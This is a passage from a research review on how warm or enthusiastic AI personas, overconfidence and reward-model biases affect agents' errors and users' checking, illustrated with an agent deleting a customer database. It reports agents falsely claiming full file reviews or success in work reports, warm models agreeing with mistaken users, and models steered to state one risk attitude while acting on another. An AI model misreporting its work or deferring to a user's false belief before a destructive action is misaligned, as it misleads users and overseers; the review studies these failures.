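| Fine-tuning damaged the models generally | Benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics | Similar scores, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge |
| Fine-tuning weakened their safety training | Harmful requests | Similar refusal rates |
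| Warm answers were shorter (734 characters against 877) | Statistical adjustment for length | The average gap fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points |
| Any fine-tuning on these conversations causes errors | Fine-tuning three of the models on cold rewrites | Error rates changed by between 3 points more and 13 points fewer |

The most informative control used cold rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Models trained on these rewrites did about as well as the original models or better, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The warm models' extra errors therefore came from something in the warm style rather than from fine-tuning itself.

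It is less clear which part of the warm style caused the effect. The style included validating language, and a model trained to validate users may learn to agree with them, whether or not it sounds friendly. The rewriting may also have softened some facts. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, so small a sample can't rule out changes in up to about 6% of all the rewrites, or some 220 responses. The control is also a little weaker for GPT-4o, because the cold version became unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate than the warm one.

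Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for it, but the prompt still reduced accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama when users stated a wrong belief. A user who turns up a warmth setting might therefore also get less accurate answers, although the study didn't test ChatGPT's settings.

The five models are now old, and large developers use more elaborate training. Some developers may already avoid the problem, for instance by rewarding warmth and accuracy together or by training on examples of kind but honest disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest both remedies but didn't test either. They offer two possible reasons for the effect. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm text tends to be less frank. And people who rate answers may prefer a warm one to a correct one. If either explanation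 is right, the link between warmth and error comes from the training data, and better data could remove it.

Coldness isn't a general remedy, though. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), prompts that made models less agreeable or less conscientious lowered their scores on safety tests. The cold models in the *Nature* study were terse and neutral, not hostile. In the personality experiments, prompts for an extraverted character also made models less honest about facts, with hardly any effect on their knowledge. Extraversion is closer to enthusiasm than warmth is, but this finding also concerns models' statements rather than their actions.

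### Enthusiastic traits and risk-taking

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) compared how four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters describe their appetite for risk with how they choose in two games. In one, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are bad and states how many it would turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad one ends the round with a penalty, so turning over more cards is riskier. In the other, each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts. The models also filled in two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about risky activities.

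Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the probability the model gave to each possible number. Their score for the card game was

log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer).

A model with a 50% chance of turning more than half the cards scores 0, and one with a 60% chance scores about 0.4.

They then steered the models in the same way as in the emotion experiments, using directions from several sources. One source was a set of fifteen pairs of personality phrases that never mention risk. The phrases at one end included "very enthusiastic, talkative, and energized by interaction" and others for being imaginative, careless and calm. The researchers chose this mix because people with these traits tend to take more risks. "Highly sympathetic, warm" was at the cautious end, so enthusiasm and warmth were at opposite ends of the scale.

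The next table gives the median effects as multiples of the spread that random directions produced. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Personality profiles with no mention of risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker, such as "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
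| The model's own riskier and safer choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |

The personality profiles changed how the models described themselves but not what they chose. Describing the character as a thrill-seeker didn't change their choices either. Across both kinds of description, the researchers found an effect on self-description in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but no effect on choices in any of them. Making the steering up to eight times as strong didn't change the overall pattern. The explicit instructions did affect choices, but mostly through words about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". Removing these cues left only 32% of the effect.

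Steering might imitate a persona poorly, so the researchers also put the same phrases in a system prompt. For the personality profile, a median of only 12% of the total movement was in the models' choices, and the rest was in their self-descriptions. But for OLMo, 44% was in its choices. Prompts had much larger effects overall than steering at its usual strength, so even a small share of the movement could matter.

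This result is reassuring about enthusiasm, but the evidence is indirect. The phrase about enthusiasm was one of fifteen, and some of the others, such as calmness, could have counteracted it. The models also made single decisions in games with explicit odds, while an agent has to notice that a deletion is risky. The evidence is stronger that an agent that describes itself as careful may not act that way. By combining directions, the researchers could make a model report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

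Personas do change choices when they specify how to choose. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes bidding agents in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth, regardless of one's attitude to risk. Two personas that specified an attitude to risk made the agents play worse. Without a persona, agents bid 2.67 too little on average. A risk-averse persona, which told them they would pay only $4 for an even chance of $10, increased the shortfall to 4.71. A risk-seeking persona made a Claude model bid 8.40 too much.

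Dhoot and colleagues wrote more precise constitutions, which included a formula for how little the character values large gains and an instruction to calculate before choosing. The best-trained versions of two Qwen models then averaged 90% and 95% in picking the suitably cautious option across four kinds of question they had never practised. One kind required the model to commit to its choice through a tool call. Given those averages, the two models' success rates on tool calls must have been at least about 60% and 80%, respectively. Versions trained directly on worked gambles averaged between 46% and 57%.

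Training for caution also had unwanted effects. One Gemma model became so cautious that it turned down every favourable gamble in a separate test. All four models became more inclined to take smaller rewards sooner, which the training was not meant to do. The constitution also called for caution only with the character's own resources. When acting with the user's resources, the character was supposed to follow the user's preferences. A developer would therefore need to write a different trait to make an agent cautious about deleting a customer database, which belongs to someone else.

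### From answers to tool calls

Several experiments come close to testing whether a warm or lively persona makes an agent careless, but each leaves out part of the question. Dhoot and colleagues trained a "welcoming" persona as a control, the keeper of a small-town mineral hall who greets every visitor kindly. They also had questions that required a tool call, but they gave these only to the untrained models, the risk-averse versions and the versions trained on gambles, not to the welcoming persona.

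Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 tool-using agents in scenarios that contained no harmful request. In one, a hospital is overwhelmed and the agent could speed up its work by sending patient records to an outside server. The persona an agent received strongly affected how often it took risky actions, but the personas differed in their attitude to risk, not in warmth or cheer. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) varied extraversion and emotion in teams of coding agents, and scored the finished code against hidden tests. Those tests measure whether the code works, not whether an agent checked before it overwrote a file.

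Sun and colleagues came closest to measuring pausing when they steered emotions in a small agent. When they raised its sense of control, which is arguably part of sounding assured, the agent revised its plans 38% less often than when they lowered it. Its plans were also much better when its sense of control was raised, so fewer revisions didn't necessarily mean less care.

Persona effects vary a great deal between models and situations. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases, even though it included no instruction against coding. The same persona had practically no effect on GPT-5.5. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story around a task could override an agent's persona altogether. A cheerful persona could therefore make one agent hasty and leave another unchanged, so a result from one model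 may not hold for another.

The warmth study's finding about mistaken users is the one most likely to carry over to agents. Suppose a user writes, "I'm pretty sure that's just the old test copy. Sorry, it's been an awful week." This message combines a wrong belief with sadness, and both widened the warm models' error gap. If a warm agent agrees with the user, it has a reason to skip checking the login records. The warm models still refused harmful requests, but that wouldn't prevent this mistake, because a request to delete old test data isn't harmful.

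Unlike the question-answering models, an agent has some protection against a user's mistake because it can check the facts itself. One query might show that the billing system used the database last night, and even an agreeable agent may find that hard to ignore. Warmth would then do harm mainly by making the agent less likely to run the query, an effect that tests of factual answers can't measure. It is reasonable on current evidence to suspect that warmth training makes agents defer to mistaken users, but the claim that an enthusiastic tone makes them reckless is much more speculative.

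The personas of real agents also often contain rules about behavior as well as tone. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a default persona file with instructions to skip phrases like "Great question!", to "Be resourceful before asking", to be careful with emails and public posts, and to be bold with internal work such as reading and organizing. An agent could easily class cleaning up old test data as organizing, and so do it boldly. This persona is drier than most, but it still discourages questions. Replacing the file with a bubblier one would change the rule about asking as well as the tone, so an experimenter would have to keep that rule fixed to learn what the tone does.

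## How overconfident agents are, and why

An agent can misjudge its chances of success whatever its persona. In tests, coding agents expect to succeed much more often than they do, and they are only slightly more confident about the tasks they complete than about the ones they fail. That small difference is the worse problem for a user who wants the agent to stop before a risky action, because it makes the agent's doubts a poor guide to which action is risky.

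### Before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three agents 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work, it could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes), either in the ordinary way or with instructions to look for bugs first.

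| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

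Guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, so even the best of these agents barely distinguished its successes from its failures. All three did slightly better before the task than after it, although they had less information then. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences aren't statistically significant and could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch looks plausible whether or not it works. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. It first estimated a 45% chance of success, because it lacked the exact name the setting needed. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

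Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which is below its real success rate. Its confidence fell more on tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). An agent that paused whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts at least as often as failing ones.

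Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration, at about twice the cost ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23). GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally on good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), and rescaling the original numbers would have calibrated them better. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so those two reviewers may have found more faults, though the sample is too small to be sure. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% because it correctly noticed that a later function would drop the new field.

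### When failure costs a dollar

An agent that takes on work it can't do may have misjudged its chance of success, or it may have a good estimate and ignore it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tries to separate the two by offering models nine paid contracts in a row. Each was a Python problem that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and declining was free. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it received the result before the next offer. The researchers chose problems so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

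When gains and losses are equal, a model whose only goal is profit should accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance on contracts that it completes half the time. By that estimate, each contract is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = 60 cents. The decision to accept follows correctly from the estimate, but the estimate is wrong, and the true value is zero.

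Nearly all the models' choices fitted a rule of accepting contracts above some level of confidence and declining them below it. The rule was cautious, since the threshold was above 50%. (A model that accepts only above 80%, for instance, treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as winning one is good.) But the models' confidence estimates started too high and, on average, stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed what it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts and began to make money. Its modest ability to tell which problems it could solve hadn't improved, but being choosier made that ability profitable.

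This result is more encouraging than the finding by Wang and colleagues that models barely respond to the penalty for an error. The two are compatible because every contract had the same stake, one dollar. An agent could do well on the contracts and still delete a $50,000 database when it is only confident enough to justify deleting a $20 one.

The estimates and decisions were also not fully separate, because the models gave both in a single line of text. A model already inclined to accept may have stated an estimate to match that decision. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more closely than correctness makes this plausible. A stricter test would collect the estimate and the decision in separate sessions.

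Barkan and colleagues also had ten models work through 499 longer coding tasks, giving a new confidence estimate after every tool call. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, but by the end it was high for both, so it was most informative early on. Models that reason at length before answering were no better than the others. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude's confidence fell during the work. A separate copy watched the work in that experiment, whereas Barkan and colleagues had each agent rate its own run. The models and instructions also differed, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

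### What newer agents add

Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that newer agents are better calibrated. Claude models did notably well on both sets of tasks. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from faulty tests. In the customer-service benchmark they used, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and an agent that solves such a task correctly and says so looks overconfident. When the researchers kept only the 26 sound tasks, calibration improved markedly. Other benchmarks may contain similar errors, so the gaps Kaddour and colleagues measured may be somewhat inflated, though they are large enough that they are probably real.

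*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence separated successes from failures poorly at first and much better near the end, and this pattern held across three ways of asking for it. Kaddour and colleagues found the reverse with patches. The difference may come from the tasks. Two of the benchmarks in *Last Step Matters* involve searching the web, where an agent may not find the decisive page until late, whereas a finished patch can look right when it is wrong. Either way, an agent may need to delete something in the middle of a task, when its confidence is least useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the outcome of the whole task can make early confidence more reliable.

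Some recent models are underconfident on some tasks. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 67%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 88%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 63% and 64%. But for five of the six models, confidence in individual answers was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. The experiment used only three texts and no tools, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

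For the newest agents, there is better evidence about what they claim to have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. All the files fitted into each model's context, so it could have read them all. The researchers then compared the agent's report with the record of its tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. These are the results for three of the models, over 100 runs each.

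| | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |

Across all twelve models, 68% of reviews were incomplete, and in 80% of those the agent misled the reader by claiming full coverage or not mentioning the gap. An agent might have good reasons to read selectively, but it was asked to explain how it had scoped the review. The false claims also hid real failures, since agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed the defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

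Smyth and colleagues measured errors that the agents could have caught, because the list of files each agent had opened was already in its context. They weren't bad forecasts, which concern something the agent can't yet know, since nobody asked the agents for a probability. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily fix these errors, because the agent would have to check its own record before writing the report.

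Agents often have good evidence for one claim but report a larger one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated the success of the task. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code to a server and wrote "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the change the user was waiting for hadn't arrived. An agent could likewise confirm that its delete command works and write that the cleanup is safe, even though a working command doesn't show that the database is disposable.

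### How a dislike of hedging reaches the model

One cause of overconfidence is the preferences of the people who compare answers during post-training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the answers that raters had chosen with those they had rejected, and found that raters marked down hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, so plain statements did best.

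The raters' choices then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score R. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one. If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it leads by 2 points, they are 88% and 0.13. Training therefore widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, using whatever features distinguish them. If hedges appear more often in rejected answers, a hedge starts to lower the score by itself, including on questions where a careful expert would have hedged.

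In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 and the other with a rating of 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer.

The bias has persisted in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking at the time. A sensible reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. All five scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

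In the last step, the assistant learns from the reward model to write whatever scores well. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one earns none, and a hedge loses half a point whether the answer is right or wrong. Whether the assistant is 95% or 55% sure, it scores higher without the hedge, so it learns to drop hedges altogether. Consistent with this, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while models without that training did the opposite. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after such training and found that the confidence the models stated afterwards was bunched near the top of the scale.

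The effect on calibration is less clear than the bias itself. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary reward training made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in most of their comparisons. On maths problems that the model worked through step by step, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, closer to the model's stated confidence.

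A model can also report its confidence accurately and still mislead through its wording. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every reply as "The answer is X." Its reported confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user who reads only the sentences will be misled 15 times. DeVilling presents no new data, but the argument fits the reward-model evidence, which is about wording. A developer who corrects an agent's probabilities would still need to check whether the agent writes "this is the disposable copy" when it is only 70% confident.

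### Learning to imitate and learning to win

Human raters can't fully explain overconfidence, because developers also train agents with automatic rewards, such as rewards for code that passes its tests. This training can produce overconfidence even if no one dislikes hedged answers. The reason is clearest in comparison with imitation training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of example answers.

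Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time in some situation and answer B 30%, with nothing to tell the cases apart. A model trained to imitate examples of the right answers minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 70%, which matches how often A is right. Now suppose the model instead earns a point for each right answer. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, it is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If it always answers A, it is right in 70%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, which is too high as a measure of confidence because A is still right only 70% of the time.

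Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument formally in *Know When You're Wrong* and test it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained three copies on the same data, covering seven sets of questions. One copy learned by imitation, one by GRPO (which rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem) and one by DPO (which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers). They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its answers, or to "Yes" when they asked it whether an answer was correct.

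| | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Imitation greatly improved both measures. The calibration error also fell a little under GRPO and DPO, which Xie and colleagues attribute to better accuracy. The starting model had already been through reward-based training, so this experiment shows that imitation can repair miscalibration and that more reward training mostly doesn't. It can't show that reward training caused the miscalibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate than those trained by imitation, but most of their confidence scores stayed close to 1.

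Reward training can also produce well-calibrated probabilities if the reward depends on them and the training method doesn't distort the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of chance events. Those trained with GRPO gave the highest available probability to anything more likely than not and the lowest to everything else. Two other reward methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated predictions. GRPO did too once the researchers removed the step that rescales rewards by how much they vary within a group, which cut its calibration error from 0.24 to below 0.01.

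A reward for correct answers alone doesn't depend on how confident the agent says it is. An agent that succeeds earns the same whether it said 99% or 60%, and one that fails isn't penalised for having said 99%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models and found that rewarding only correct answers left the models most overconfident, while rewards that used the Brier score to penalise misplaced confidence left them well calibrated. Large developers don't publish enough about their rewards to tell how much this explains overconfidence in the agents people use. A reward for passing tests would also explain some of the agents' false reports if the grader checks only the result and not whether the report matches what the agent did.

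### More confidence in its own answers

Models are also surer of an answer when it appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's, and the model was asked how likely it was to be correct. The test covered every option, right and wrong.

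The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the model's probabilities, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The difference in stated percentage was less than 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 35 for the larger Qwen3. Calibration was worse in every case when the answer appeared as the model's own. The text was identical either way, so better answers can't explain the higher confidence.

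The same models were much better calibrated before post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised the calibration error by 13 points, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Their post-trained models had learned from both imitation and rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison which one made calibration worse.

It is uncertain how much this matters for agents. Kaddour and colleagues had two agents review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 points more confident in its own patches than in Gemini's, but Gemini was 19 points more confident in GPT's patches than in its own. Differences in patch quality could explain some of this. Both reviewers were overconfident about both sets of patches, so an agent can evidently be far too optimistic about another agent's work as well.

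The finding does, however, make it riskier for an agent to rely on its own notes. The agent may trust "this is the disposable copy" more when it wrote the claim itself than when a user did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. A harness could do the same before a deletion by passing the agent's claim to a fresh session as someone else's. This would be easy to test, but it might backfire in models that tend to agree with users, a tendency that warmth training strengthened in the *Nature* study.

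### What a threshold can and can't do

A confidence threshold that rises with the stakes works only if the agent tends to be less confident about wrong deletions than right ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so requiring at least 70% confidence would have stopped only about 38% of the failures.

A hypothetical case shows why a stricter threshold doesn't help much. An agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Its stated confidence in each deletion is always 99%, 95% or 80%.

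| Stated confidence | Right deletions | Wrong deletions | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 450 | 42 | 91% |
| 95% | 270 | 32 | 89% |
| 80% | 180 | 26 | 87% |

The agent's AUROC is 0.55, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's when it reviewed finished patches. If the agent must ask whenever its confidence is below 95%, it asks 206 questions and 74 wrong deletions go through. With a 99% threshold, it asks 508 questions and 42 go through. Asking about 508 deletions picked at random would let 49 through, so using the agent's confidence saves seven more databases than asking at random. At $50,000 each, the remaining 42 would cost $2.1 million. The only rule that would prevent them all is to ask about every deletion, regardless of the agent's confidence.

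The same thresholds would work if the agent's confidence better separated right deletions from wrong ones. Suppose its confidence in the right deletions stays the same, but it gives 80% to 90 of the 100 wrong ones, 95% to 8 and 99% to 2. The AUROC is then 0.87. Asking the user whenever confidence is below 95% takes 270 questions and lets 10 wrong deletions through. Asking below 99% takes 548 questions and lets 2 through. Two losses of $50,000 may still be too many, but asking now catches most of the wrong deletions.

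Better calibration alone wouldn't do this. In the first case, a developer could correct the agent's stated confidence from 99%, 95% and 80% to 91%, 89% and 87%. The agent would then be almost perfectly calibrated, but the same 42 wrong deletions would still be in its most confident group, and any threshold that let that group through would let them through too.

The corrected numbers would still be useful, because they show how little the agent knows. If a question costs $1 and the user catches every mistake, asking is worthwhile once the loss from a mistake reaches about $8 for the agent's least confident group and about $12 for its most confident group. Below $8 the agent should never ask about these deletions, and above $12 it should always ask, so its confidence affects the decision only within that narrow range. For a customer database, the agent would have to decide to ask based on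 what it is about to delete, because its discrimination is too weak for any confidence it could honestly state to justify going ahead.

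## How an assistant's tone affects what users check

When an agent can't tell which of its deletions are wrong, its user has to catch the mistakes. Experiments with chatbots suggest that people accept more wrong answers from a warm assistant and notice fewer errors when an explanation sounds confident. It is much less clear whether tone changes how often people look for evidence themselves. No published experiment seems to have varied an agent's tone while people decided whether to let it act.

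### Liking, trusting, agreeing and checking

Suppose the agent with the cleanup job writes, "Good news, this is just the old test copy! Shall I clear it out?" The user may like the agent more for its tone, or say in a survey that they trust it. They may agree that the database is a test copy and allow the deletion. Or they may open the database and check last night's logins, which is the only one of these reactions that could reveal that the agent is wrong.

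Researchers often measure one reaction to an assistant and draw conclusions about another. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is risky. In its experiment, 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted flaw, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

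Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), but people with higher agreement or trust reported errors less often (correlations of −0.29 and −0.45). So a survey of trust would mostly have shown who agreed with the verdict, and very little about who had read the reasoning critically.

### What people say they like and trust

People seem to prefer different manners for different tasks. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), Abukar, Zhai and Fu gave 26 people three assistants built on the same model. One was energetic and sociable, one structured and careful, and one neutral. Participants used them to plan a holiday, choose a phone and assess a claim about a detox diet. They rated their trust and willingness to delegate highest for the energetic assistant on the holiday, the neutral one on the phone, and the careful one on the diet claim.

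This fits the idea that an assistant should sound more careful when a mistake could do harm. But the tasks differed in more than their stakes, and most participants were young men with a background in computing. They also only rated the assistants, so a high score for the careful one doesn't show whether people checked its health advice more or less closely.

A larger experiment varied optimism separately from other parts of an assistant's manner. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people chatted for three minutes with an AI fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. The fundraiser was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, which made eight versions. Participants then rated it and decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

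Participants saw the least risk in dealing with the fundraiser when it was optimistic and rational, and the most when it was pessimistic and rational. They also rated pessimistic versions as slightly less trustworthy (by about 0.2 points) and slightly less competent (by about 0.4 points).

Donations didn't differ significantly across the eight versions (p = 0.07). If anything, people gave slightly more to the pessimistic fundraisers, whom they trusted less, but this result was borderline and the effect was tiny. Across the whole sample, though, each extra point of trust went with about €0.97 more in donations. A researcher who had measured only trust would therefore have predicted that optimism raises donations, which the experiment didn't find.

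In a separate test with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether the fundraiser was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 38% to 49% recognised the versions labelled pessimistic and rational as rational. The finding about the riskiest version may therefore have more to do with the fundraiser's pessimism than with its rationality.

Cheerful agents may have trouble sounding unsure. In the same test, Genç and colleagues told the submissive fundraisers to ask more questions and use words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". When the fundraiser was also optimistic, only about a quarter of people recognised it as submissive. Genç and colleagues suggest that optimism may itself sound confident and mask the other cues. The cues may instead have been too faint, since the submissive versions didn't use measurably fewer words of certainty. If optimism does mask doubt, a user could read "I think this is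 probably the test copy!" as more certain than the agent meant.

### Agreement with a warm assistant

The clearest evidence that warmth affects agreement comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source.

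Half the participants got a neutral chatbot and half got a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Each rewritten answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. These answers were enthusiastic as well as warm, so the experiment is more relevant to upbeat agents than the label "warm" suggests, but it can't separate the effect of enthusiasm from that of warmth.

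When the chatbots were wrong, the odds that people agreed were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.03). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 66%, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth probably makes people agree more in general. That would help them whenever the assistant is right, and in this quiz the warm chatbot's users did about as well overall as the others. With deletions, however, the harm from one wrong approval can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of right ones.

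Warmth could also make a model wrong more often while making users more likely to accept its wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer raised their error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Suppose a neutral model is wrong 20% of the time and its users accept half of its wrong answers, so they believe 10 wrong answers for every 100 the model gives. If a warm version is wrong 27.4% of the time and its users accept 67% of those answers, they believe about 18. Nobody has measured the two effects together, so this example only shows how they would combine.

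Another experiment by the same research group had a different result for warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the dangers and recommended setting money aside for them. Participants decided whether to approve that budget, then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't tailor its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. It used the same counterarguments in every version.

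Participants in this experiment rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers took the drop as a sign of how persuasive the assistant had been. The score doesn't measure confidence in the assistant, or whether people believed something false, since neither side of the fictional dispute was right.

With untailored explanations, warmth made the drop about 7 points smaller, so the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one. With tailored explanations, warmth made the drop about 4 points larger. These two effects differed statistically significantly (p = 0.017). The neutral, untailored version persuaded people most, although the warm, tailored version did about as well.

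Among participants who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% changed their minds and rejected it, whichever assistant they had talked to. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on that share or on stated trust.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, and that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. They didn't test either explanation. The quiz participants had less reason to be suspicious, because they were looking up facts and the chatbot had no obvious position to defend. An agent asking for permission falls between these two cases, because it usually states a fact about the database but also asks the user to agree to something.

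### Do hedges work only on wrong answers?

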